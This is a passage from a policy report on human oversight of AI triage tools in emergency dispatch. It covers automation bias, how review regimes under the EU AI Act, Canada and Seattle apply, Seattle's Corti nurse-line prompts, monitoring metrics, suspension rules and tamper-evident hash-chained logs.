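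People also defer to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

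The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study did not test whether people catch errors. Every cadet also received advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds without it. But the result does suggest that a second human reviewer may add little if that person simply hears the first reviewer's opinion. This is a known problem with two-person approval, and it would remain if the advice came from a colleague instead of a machine.

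### What a reviewer can do with 3,820 alerts

A reviewer's value also depends on how many of the alerts are false. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests, and its model has 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, close to the figures for the Copenhagen model. The model flags 850 of the arrests, but it also flags 3% of the other 99,000 calls, or 2,970 false alarms. Only 22% of the 3,820 alerts are true, even though the model classifies about 97% of all calls correctly.

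The table shows what different reviewers would do with those alerts.

| Reviewer | True alerts kept | False alarms kept | Share of kept alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 850 | 2,970 | 22% |
| Keeps 95% of true alerts and rejects 90% of false alarms | about 808 | 297 | 73% |
| Keeps 95% of true alerts and rejects half of false alarms | about 808 | 1,485 | 35% |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 425 | 1,485 | 22% |

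Before review, the odds that an alert is true are 850 to 2,970, or about 0.29. Review multiplies those odds by the share of true alerts kept divided by the share of false alarms kept. The careful reviewer keeps 95% of true alerts and 10% of false alarms, which multiplies the odds by 9.5. The mediocre reviewer also keeps 95% of true alerts but keeps 50% of false alarms, which multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Accepting every alert leaves the odds unchanged, and so does rejecting alerts at random. A reviewer who rejects half the alerts at random would have a high override rate but would discard 425 real arrests without making the remaining alerts more reliable. An agency therefore can't tell whether review works by counting overrides unless it also finds out which ones were right.

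Even the careful reviewer discards about 42 true alerts. The model misses another 150 arrests, which a reviewer who sees only alerts has no chance to catch.

Dispatchers are better placed to recognise these arrests because they hear the whole call. Suppose they would recognise 60% of the 150 missed arrests without help, leaving 60 unrecognised. If they take the lack of an alert as reassurance and recognise only 40%, 90 go unrecognised. The model would have contributed to 30 more unrecognised arrests without making a wrong recommendation that anyone could review. To find such cases, an agency has to compare its calls with hospital or ambulance records, as the Copenhagen researchers did with Denmark's cardiac arrest registry.

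### Whether oversight rules can do harm

If reviewers often fail, a rule that relies on them can give false comfort. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. His argument runs as follows:

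1. A government worries that an algorithm is inaccurate, unfair or too rigid, so it allows the algorithm only if a person oversees it.
2. People usually can't provide that protection. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones.
3. The algorithm therefore still causes the harm that worried the government.
4. Because a person is involved, officials and the public accept an algorithm that they would otherwise have rejected or improved.

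Green also argues that such policies shift blame to frontline staff, but his main point would hold even if nobody blamed them.

Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

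His evidence includes London police officers who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Giving judges more freedom to disagree would not have helped those defendants.

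Some of this evidence applies poorly to emergencies. A reviewer can look at a picture and see that there is no gun, as safety staff did at Kenwood, while a judge predicting whether a defendant will be arrested next year can't check the answer that way. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green concludes that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it without frequent overrides. This is too strong as a general rule. In the cardiac arrest example, a good reviewer raises the share of alerts that are true from 22% to 73%, which could make a mediocre model useful. But his advice to start with the algorithm is often sound. Raising the model's specificity from 97% to 99% would make 46% of its alerts true without a reviewer, a better result than the mediocre reviewer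 achieves.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer the most developed reply to this kind of criticism. They accept that oversight can fail easily and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Their answer is to define effective oversight by its results, namely fewer and less severe harms, and to set out what it needs:

- The overseer must understand enough to notice a problem and have enough control to do something about it.
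- The system must make its errors detectable, for example by showing when it is uncertain.
- The organisation must assign the job explicitly and provide training, time and clear responsibilities.

The dispatcher with three seconds and several calls waiting would meet few of these conditions. Gaube and colleagues also want layered oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The people looking across cases could find the 150 missed arrests, which someone reviewing only alerts would not see.

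Gaube and colleagues offer a framework, not evidence that oversight works. They say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and Green likewise calls it an open empirical question whether better design would improve it. They mainly differ over what should happen in the meantime. Green would require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors before relying on their review, which seems safer for decisions that could kill someone.

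### What might make reviewers better

A common proposal is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this helped, one of which, according to Holbrook and colleagues, involved planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants also answered first, but they still changed their answer in most disagreements with the machine. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged first too, and they rarely gave up a correct answer. An initial judgement probably helps most when the reviewer has solid evidence for it. It also helps accountability, because it records what the dispatcher thought before the software could influence them.

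An agency could require dispatchers to decide for themselves before seeing a recommendation to downgrade a call. This carries little risk, since the call keeps its higher priority while the dispatcher decides. The same rule would be a mistake for cardiac arrest alerts. In Copenhagen, the model recognised arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did on average, and hiding the alert until they had decided would lose that time.

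Training often consists of telling staff that the system can be wrong. Holbrook's robot told participants it could be wrong, and Robinette's showed them by making mistakes, but neither had much effect. Green cites earlier research showing that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to check.

Training with planted errors is more demanding. An agency would play recorded calls to dispatchers, include some deliberately wrong recommendations, and see which ones they caught. Planting errors in live calls would be too dangerous. None of the experiments above tested this training in a dispatch centre, but Robinette's volunteers became more doubtful when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency. This suggests putting the errors into a realistic, hurried exercise rather than a classroom presentation.

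The exercise would also let the agency estimate how many errors its staff catch, though estimates from small tests can be far off. If one dispatcher catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Testing many dispatchers would give a better estimate for the whole centre. Even that estimate may be too high, because people who expect planted errors look harder for them. The lung pathology model was wrong only about 2% of the time, and a dispatcher who has just accepted fifty good recommendations may not be looking for errors.

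The evidence for workload limits is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up correct judgements, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The doctors who used GPT-4 for patient-care tasks needed more time to complete them. An agency that buys software to reduce its staff's workload therefore can't assume they will have time to check its recommendations.

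Reducing the number of decisions that need review may be the most effective way to limit the workload. At thirty seconds each, checking a recommendation on all 100,000 calls in the example would take about 833 hours, while checking only the 3,820 alerts would take about 32. The agency also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers reach their limit. For downgrades, the safest rule is to leave the remaining calls at their original priority, because otherwise the software's downgrades would take effect without review when staff are too busy to check them.

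Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch wrong recommendations. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A fluent explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing without giving the reviewer a way to check it.

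Showing the caller's own words and the system's record on similar calls is probably more useful. A dispatcher who sees "about one in five of these alerts is a cardiac arrest" knows that most are false but that far too many are real to ignore them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. Showing the record would address the mistake that Holbrook's participants made, but it would not help with a new kind of error that the record doesn't include.

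Finally, reviewers must be able to reject a recommendation without risking their jobs. Some agencies make rejection harder. Green notes that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides, and he says researchers should evaluate such rules. These rules may prevent careless or biased overrides, like those of the judges who kept people in jail. But they also make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it, which matters when other calls are waiting.

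An agency could instead promise not to discipline dispatchers for good-faith overrides that turn out to be wrong, while still reviewing overrides for patterns of bias. It could also ask dispatchers to explain a random sample of the recommendations they accept. None of these studies tested that combination, but it would let a dispatcher who doubts a downgrade reject it immediately and give the reason after the ambulance has left.

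## Review before deployment and monitoring in use

Before deploying an AI tool, an agency can test whether its dispatchers catch the tool's errors, and it can keep testing while the tool is in use. Whether it must do so depends largely on where it is. Some rules require little more than a form, while others let elected officials refuse the technology. Seattle's fire department used AI on live emergency calls for more than two years without any public review.

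### What a review covers and what it can stop

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The article exempts systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, but it covers emergency-call triage and dispatch, which the Act lists separately under essential services.

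The agency has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. For the imaginary tool that downgraded the man on the kitchen floor, a useful answer about harm would include callers who describe symptoms through an interpreter or in words that are rare in the model's data.

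The agency sends the results of the assessment to the national authority that enforces the Act. It can then start using the system, because nobody has to approve the assessment. The agency may also rely on the vendor's assessment of a similar case. That saves work for a small call centre, but a vendor can't know how many dispatchers the centre has at night. The duty to do an assessment begins in December 2027, with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

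Canada's federal directive uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about what the department has done to reduce them. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, its risk score is reduced by 15%.

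That discount can change who approves the system. A score of 78% puts the system at Level IV, where the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve its use. With the discount, the score drops to about 66%, which is Level III, and the department's own deputy head can approve it. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but here the reward includes avoiding outside approval, and the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

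M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, requires agencies to test a high-impact system before it goes live and to complete an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can feed the system test cases and observe its outputs. A dispatch agency could replay old calls whose outcomes it knows. This is a good way to test whether a model recognises a cardiac arrest, but it works less well for a tool that suggests questions, because the recorded caller can answer only what the original dispatcher asked.

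Some American cities have surveillance ordinances that can apply to local fire and police departments. In July 2026 Seattle's fire department asked to buy up to three drones. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026), the city's ordinance required a draft impact report with a summary in eight languages, a public comment period, and approval by the council and the mayor. The department also held four information sessions. After approval, the city's chief technology officer must report to the council every year on whether the ordinance is meeting its goals, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025).

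| Review | Who carries it out | Does it cover emergency dispatch? | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The agency | Yes, for public services, from December 2027 | Not by itself |
| Canada's questionnaire | The federal department | Rarely, since most 911 services are local or provincial | Yes, at Levels III and IV, if the approver refuses |
| M-25-21 | The federal agency, plus a reviewer outside the project | Rarely, for a similar reason | Yes, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver |
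| Seattle's surveillance ordinance | The department, with public comment | Only if the city treats the tool as surveillance | Yes, if the council or mayor refuses |

The ordinance is the only one of the four that gives residents a say before elected officials decide. Its weakness is that somebody in the city must first recognise a tool as surveillance.

### Internal reviews, vendor tests and independent audits

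People use "audit" loosely for three kinds of check, which differ in who chooses the questions and who can see the data.

In an *internal review*, an agency examines its own plans. Seattle published one in August 2026 for an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. In the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the department's own experts answer the city's questions, and the city's privacy and AI team helps with the section on risks. The assessment has some practical value because it recognises that transcription errors could be life-changing, requires paramedics to check the text twice, and lets patients refuse the app. But the department names no metrics when asked which ones it will use. It says it will work with the vendor, a Danish company called Corti, on any analysis. The assessment is also dated 31 August, although the pilot was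 due to begin that month.

*Vendor testing* can be technically thorough because the vendor knows the model best, but the vendor usually chooses what to test. Before the pandemic, Corti tested whether its software could detect cardiac arrest in Seattle's calls. Success in that test would not show whether software can safely identify callers who don't need an ambulance. Missing a cardiac arrest and wrongly sending a patient away are related errors, but a model may be good at avoiding only one of them.

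An *independent audit* is done by people who don't answer to the department or the vendor. In Seattle, Garcia and Jones (2022) examined the fire department's dispatch software for the Office of City Auditor in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. Mayor Katie Wilson's office commissioned the Policing Project at New York University to audit a police centre that combines more than 500 camera feeds. The auditors found that analysts could open a live feed without recording a reason or case number, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*. A department might not report this about itself. The auditors took no position on whether to expand or dismantle the network, so that decision stayed with the mayor.

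An Illinois law passed in 2026 also requires audits, but only of large AI developers, not of the agencies that use their systems. An audit of a developer might show that a model resists misuse or that the company follows its own safety plan, but a fire chief could not learn from it whether dispatchers in Chicago accept bad recommendations from a product built on that model.

### Seattle's nurse line

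In 2019, Seattle's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, which wanted recorded 911 calls to train its software. The department rebuilt its call-taking process around custom Corti software. At first, however, it used the AI only to check completed calls, of which staff had time to check just a small share.

That year, a technology officer in the city government warned that AI could worsen bias and affect life-or-death decisions. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says that her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere".

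In 2022 the department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance. At the same time, the department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards. The city also stopped tracking those ambulances.

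The AI came later. In December 2023 the department started using it on live calls, as Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported after months of questions from The Seattle Times. The process has four steps:

1. Corti's software listens to every 911 medical call.
2. When it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen.
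3. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller.
4. If the dispatcher does, a nurse takes over, and any ambulance the nurse orders falls outside the city's time standards.

A 2024 Corti press release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 the department corrected the figure to 32%. The department had no metrics to publish on whether callers were better or worse off. It also could not give a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which total about $260,000 a year. Callers did not know that software was analysing what they said.

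The city also had not assessed the live prompts under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he couldn't see how the tool had gone unreviewed. His doubt is fair, since the auditor's 2022 surveillance review covered dispatch software that recommends which units to send, and the prompts help decide whether the city sends a unit at all. The paramedics' note-taking app, which comes from the same vendor and seems less risky, got a published assessment.

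Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and The Urbanist's account of the city's AI pilots described Corti as a tool for analysing non-emergency calls. Readers of that description would not have learned that the software listened to every 911 medical call.

### What the prompts did not cause

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022 and was put through to the nurse line. She called back several times but waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

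OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the tool contributed to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The summary, which is marked as AI-generated, is wrong on this point because the live prompts began the year after Hogan's call and could not have influenced the dispatcher who transferred her.

Her case is still relevant to a review of the tool because it shows where the software was sending people. The prompts increased use of a service where a ten-hour wait did not breach the contract. A reviewer who tested only whether the model classified calls correctly would have missed this.

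### Whether it is enough that dispatchers decide

The department and Corti have a reasonable defence. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti said trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that the rise in transfers was consistent with them. The department also described its approach as conservative, and it did spend years using the AI only on completed calls. Ambulances are scarce, and sending fewer to minor complaints could free one for someone in cardiac arrest.

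The promise not to penalise dispatchers removes one obvious reason to defer to the software, but it doesn't show that the extra transfers were safe. If the prompts caused the 32% increase, as Sayre's statement implied, they changed what dispatchers decided, even though dispatchers still made the decisions. Nobody has published evidence on whether those decisions improved.

An agency has to judge the tool by the additional callers transferred because of its prompts, since overall results could hide a problem. For example, a centre might have transferred 1,000 callers a year before it used the tool, of whom 20 (2%) turned out to need an ambulance quickly. It now transfers 1,320. If 32 of the additional 320 callers need an ambulance quickly, the overall rate is 3.9%, which might look tolerable, but the rate among the additional callers is 10%, five times the old rate.

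Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. According to a report on a 2025 symposium, he said that this hadn't happened, but that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should next turn it on for more serious calls. It is hard to see what the department had validated, because although the software ran and transfers rose, the benefit he hoped for did not appear and no outcomes had been published.

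### The council's questions

In September 2026 a Seattle City Council committee questioned fire officials. Chief Harold Scoggins repeated that the dispatcher decides, and Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed keeping humans in the loop. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that Scoggins also acknowledged that the city was not tracking the transferred calls. He told the committee that they were "now out of our system" because the department had classed them as lower-level emergencies.

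The most serious flaw in the arrangement is probably that the tool moves callers from a service the city measures to one it doesn't. If a prompt is wrong and the patient waits six hours, the city's response times won't show the error. They might even improve, because the ambulances still counted have fewer calls to answer.

The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered through the nurse line and to consider time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already track these waits. Beekman notes in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Seattle could have asked for the data more easily before signing.

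Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI, but gave few details. In November, after the 2019 memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend the live prompts until a public evaluation was complete. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* reports that the mayor's office has promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's AI uses, but this summary is partly machine-written and its details may be unreliable.

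### Telling callers in New Orleans and elsewhere

New Orleans faced a similar complaint about the voice agent that answers some calls about known crashes. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, wrote that the city had never announced the agent and that callers were never told. Axios confirmed that the agent exists, but "never announced" is overstated because a federal web page described the agent in 2024, though residents had little reason to read it.

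Agencies have no time to explain an AI system during an emergency call, so they do better to invite public comment before launch, when residents can still object. Seattle's paramedics, however, will have time to tell most patients about the note-taking app, and the department has given them wording to use.

### What an agency should measure

Before launch, the agency can run the tool for a few months without showing its recommendations to dispatchers. Ramos argues for this kind of phased approach, with validation and continued human judgement. A silent trial also shows how often dispatchers make mistakes without the tool, which the agency needs to know to judge whether the tool helps.

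Once the tool is live, five measures matter most.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly lowered priorities | Lowered calls that needed the faster response, divided by all lowered calls | Ambulance and hospital records |
| Missed events | Real events with no alert, divided by all real events | Hospital records or a disease registry |
| Errors by language and group | The first two measures, calculated separately for each group | Interpreter records, patient records, test calls |
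| Override rate | Recommendations that dispatchers reject, divided by all recommendations | The dispatch system's log |
| Patient outcomes | Survival, time to treatment, unplanned hospital admission | Hospital records |

An agency that divides by the wrong total will get a misleading error rate. If 30 of 1,000 lowered calls were lowered wrongly, the error rate is 3%. Dividing those 30 by all 100,000 calls the agency received gives 0.03%, which looks excellent but is almost useless for judging the tool.

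Staff also can't check everything. Lake County, Indiana, openly uses a voice agent for non-emergency calls and has a staff member check its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The agent handled more than 35,000 calls in six months, or about 190 a day. At three minutes a call, listening to all of them would take nearly ten hours a day. It is more realistic to review a random sample, along with every case in which the person called back within a few hours. Call-backs are easy to count, and they can reveal an overly long wait before any hospital record does.

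Averages can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose dispatchers lower the priority of 2,000 calls, 1,900 from people who speak English and 100 from people who speak through an interpreter. If 19 of the English calls (1%) and 8 of the interpreted calls (8%) should have kept the higher priority, the overall error rate is only 1.35%. With so few interpreted calls, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, but even the low end is well above 1%.

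Call centres rarely record a caller's race or disability, so an agency may have to look for these differences in other ways. It can match calls to patient records afterwards. It can also have speakers with different accents or speech impairments record the same script and compare what the software recommends. The 2019 memo in Seattle raised these risks, and tests like this would have been possible before December 2023.

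Outcomes are the hardest measure to interpret, since patients recover or die for many reasons. The best method is to have a computer randomly withhold some of the alerts, as the Copenhagen researchers did. In Seattle this would be fairly easy to justify, because a caller whose prompt was withheld would still get the department's ordinary service. The agency would then compare all the flagged callers in the two groups, whether or not the dispatcher followed the prompt. This would take time, because the agency would need about 2,300 flagged calls in each group to reliably detect a rise in serious harm from 1% to 2%.

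### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate can result from either a good tool or dispatchers who have stopped checking its recommendations. An agency may still be tempted to rely on the rate because the dispatch system records it automatically. The table shows 1,000 recommendations to lower a call's priority at each of two imaginary centres.

| | Accurate tool, careful dispatchers | Poor tool, deferential dispatchers |
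|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that dispatchers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Good recommendations that dispatchers reject | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongly lowered calls | 0 | 80 |

To tell the two centres apart, someone has to review the recommendations that dispatchers *accepted*. A random sample of 200 would contain no errors at the first centre and about 16 at the second. Checking the sample would take an experienced reviewer with access to the ambulance records perhaps a few days.

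Changes in the rate at which dispatchers reject recommendations are more informative than its level. If they reject 9% in the first month and 2% a year later, either the tool has improved or they have got used to agreeing with it, which is known as automation bias. The agency can check whether the tool has improved by running the current version on last year's calls. If its error rate hasn't fallen, automation bias is the more likely explanation.

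### When to switch the tool off

The agency should write its suspension rules before launch. Afterwards, people who have paid for a tool and praised it in public will find reasons to keep it. For a tool that lowers priorities or diverts callers, any of these results should suspend it:

- The rate of wrongly lowered priorities rises clearly above the rate without the tool.
- The rate for one language or group is clearly higher than for other callers. The agency could suspend the tool for those calls alone, if it can identify them in time.
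- A patient dies or suffers serious harm after a dispatcher accepts a recommendation to lower the call. The agency pauses recommendations for that type of call until someone has reviewed the case.
- The vendor changes the model and nobody has repeated the tests.
- The agency cannot produce the figures.

The agency needs to define "clearly" as a number of errors. If 1% of the calls that dispatchers lower without the tool are lowered wrongly, the agency would expect about ten errors in 1,000 lowered calls. It might suspend the tool at 17. A tool with the same error rate as the dispatchers would reach 17 by chance only about 3% of the time, while a tool with twice that rate would reach it nearly 80% of the time. If the agency ran this check every month, a tool that matched the dispatchers would have more than a one in four chance of being suspended unnecessarily at least once in a year. That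 seems acceptable, since the dispatchers can go back to the written protocol during an investigation.

A small centre might take a year to collect 1,000 lowered calls, which is too long to wait. It could pool its figures with other centres that use the same version of the tool, or rely more on reviewing individual cases.

The rule about serious harm requires the agency to pause the software, though nobody suspends a whole call centre when a dispatcher makes a fatal mistake. The stricter treatment makes sense because a model may repeat the same mistake every time a caller uses the same words, while a dispatcher's mistake usually affects one call. The pause gives the agency time to find out whether the mistake is likely to recur. It should be short, and it need not imply that anyone was at fault.

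Seattle's prompts would fail the last test on the list, since the city doesn't know how long the diverted callers wait. If suspending the prompts returned transfers to their earlier level, about a quarter of the callers who now go to the nurse line would need some other response, and the fire department says it is already short of units. The department could reduce this added demand by first tracking the waits, then restoring the prompts for a randomly chosen half of the flagged calls as part of a published evaluation. Extending the prompts to more serious calls should wait for the evaluation's results.

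## Logs, incident reports and investigations

An agency that pauses an AI tool after a death can find out what went wrong only if it recorded enough at the time. A dispatcher who took sixty calls that shift may remember nothing about one prompt from the tool, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. The investigation then depends on the log, the time-stamped record of what the system produced and what people did with it.

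### What a log has to hold

The hypothetical case of the man on the kitchen floor, whose call was downgraded, shows how much information an investigator needs. The table lists the entries for his call, number 4471.

| Record | Entry for call 4471 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The audio, and a transcript with "he's snoring" | Whether the software misheard the call or misjudged it |
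| Model version | 3.2, with that night's settings | Whether later tests use the same software |
| Output | Lower from priority 1 to priority 2 | What the tool recommended |
| Confidence | 91% | Whether the tool rated the case as doubtful |
| Screen | The exact text and its position | Whether the dispatcher could see the wife's words |
| Viewer | Dispatcher at console 7, prompt opened at 21:05:09 | Whether anyone looked before the change |
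| Choice and reason | Accepted at 21:05:21, "asleep, breathing" | What the dispatcher believed |
| Later corrections | Priority 1 restored at 21:11:20 | How long the wrong priority lasted |

The agency needs to keep the audio as well as the transcript. A transcript might show only that a wife described her husband as asleep, while the recording may contain his gasps. The agency also has to store the model's output, because replaying the call later may not reproduce it. Some models give different answers to the same input, and a vendor that hosts its own model can update it after the call.

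Reasons are the hardest entry to collect. A dispatcher can't type a sentence during a life-threatening emergency, and a menu of ready-made reasons may encourage people to pick the first one. Asking for a few words after the call is more realistic, and the log should show when the dispatcher wrote them so that nobody mistakes them for a note made during the call. Corrections should also appear as new entries, because if restoring priority 1 overwrites the old value, the six minutes at the wrong priority disappear from the record.

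### One call and three dispatchers

Suppose the agency uses the version of the tool that lowers the priority after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher accepts or objects sooner. The call goes like this:

- 21:04: The dispatcher answers. The wife gives her address and says that her husband is on the kitchen floor, snoring. The written protocol makes the call priority 1, and an ambulance sets off.
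- 21:05: At 21:05:03 the tool recommends priority 2 and starts its countdown. The priority drops within the minute, and the ambulance turns off towards another call.
- 21:06: The dispatcher tells the wife that help is on its way and ends the call.
- 21:11: The wife rings back because her husband has gone quiet. The dispatcher restores priority 1.

This sequence could mean that the dispatcher agreed with the tool, never saw the prompt or had no time to deal with it. Investigators can use other entries to determine which.

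| Entry | Agreed | Never saw the prompt | Had no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt appears | 21:05:04, in front | 21:05:04, hidden behind the map | 21:05:04, in front |
| Other work, from the phone system | None | None | On a second call from 21:04:58 to 21:05:31 |
| Dispatcher opens the prompt | 21:05:09 | No entry | 21:05:31 |
| Dispatcher's choice | Accepts at 21:05:21 | No entry | No entry |
| What lowers the priority | The dispatcher's click | The countdown, at 21:05:33 | The countdown, at 21:05:33 |

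If the agency logged only the recommendation and the final priority, a hurried supervisor could write "dispatcher did not object" about all three cases. That description would not show that the first case probably calls for better training or a better model, the second for a different screen layout, and the third for more staff or a longer countdown.

The log entry that clears the busy dispatcher of blame comes from the phone system, so the phone system's clock has to match the AI tool's. If the phone system's clock ran forty seconds fast, the second call would appear to begin at 21:05:38, after the countdown ended, and the dispatcher would seem to have been free during the countdown.

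Even a complete log can't show what someone was paying attention to, so somebody still has to ask them. The dispatcher who agreed had the prompt open for twelve seconds, which is long enough to compare it with the wife's words, but may have been looking at the map instead. At Kenwood High School, the time of the cancellation was clear, but it took an inquiry to explain why the principal noticed it too late.

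### Making later changes visible

After a death, someone may be tempted to alter the log to make it look better. A cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code of fixed length, makes this easier to detect. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

To chain the entries, the system calculates each code from the new entry and the code before it:

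code 212 = H(code 211 + entry 212)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining the two texts. If a manager changes entry 212 from "countdown expired" to "dispatcher accepted", an auditor who recalculates code 212 will get a result that doesn't match the stored code. The manager could replace the stored code too, but code 213 depends on code 212 and would then stop matching, and so on to the end of the log.

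Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all the codes in seconds. The agency therefore needs to send the latest code to an outsider, such as the city auditor, perhaps once an hour. If someone later rewrote the entries covered by that code, the recalculated code would not match the auditor's copy. A change to a newer entry could still escape notice if it was made before the next code went out.

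Chaining also can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the software recorded that a prompt was in front of the map when it was behind it, the chain would preserve the error. Chaining can't reveal events the system never logged either, such as a supervisor shouting across the room to leave the call at priority 2.

Data protection law may one day require the agency to delete the wife's recording, but deleting a log entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the recording separately and put only its hash in the log, so that the agency can delete the recording without invalidating the rest of the chain.

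### A pilot that logged every recommendation

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a city pilot of Climate RADAR, a system that turns data on floods and heatwaves into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. Staff had asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong, so the pilot logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. The design also includes hashes of the data, model and prompt. A person has to confirm any citywide siren or shelter opening, and the system logs the reason.

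Lim credits the logging with increasing staff trust, which was rated 4.4 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence about logging, because the paper's main results give almost the same trust rating, 4.41, for the whole system. In that study of 52 users, the older way of working was rated 3.38. Users also reported a lower workload with the new system and followed its advice much more often (79% against 42%), so they had other reasons to trust it. Lim planned comparisons with versions without the risk model, the safety filters or the coordination module, but not with one without the log.

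The pilot covered one city, and the ratings were short-term. Trust is also a questionable measure of a log's value, since people can trust a bad system, as the volunteers did when they followed a faulty robot through smoke. A more useful test would be to plant an error in an exercise, give investigators the log and see whether they could find the cause.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

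The EU AI Act divides these duties between vendor and agency.

| Article | Who | Duty for high-risk systems | Minimum period or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system to record events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |
| 26(6) | Agency | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |
| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the national authority | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

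Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists required entries only for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Those logs must name the people who checked a match. A vendor could therefore argue that a dispatch tool complies without recording who opened a prompt. Article 12 probably doesn't cover the phone system's record of the second call.

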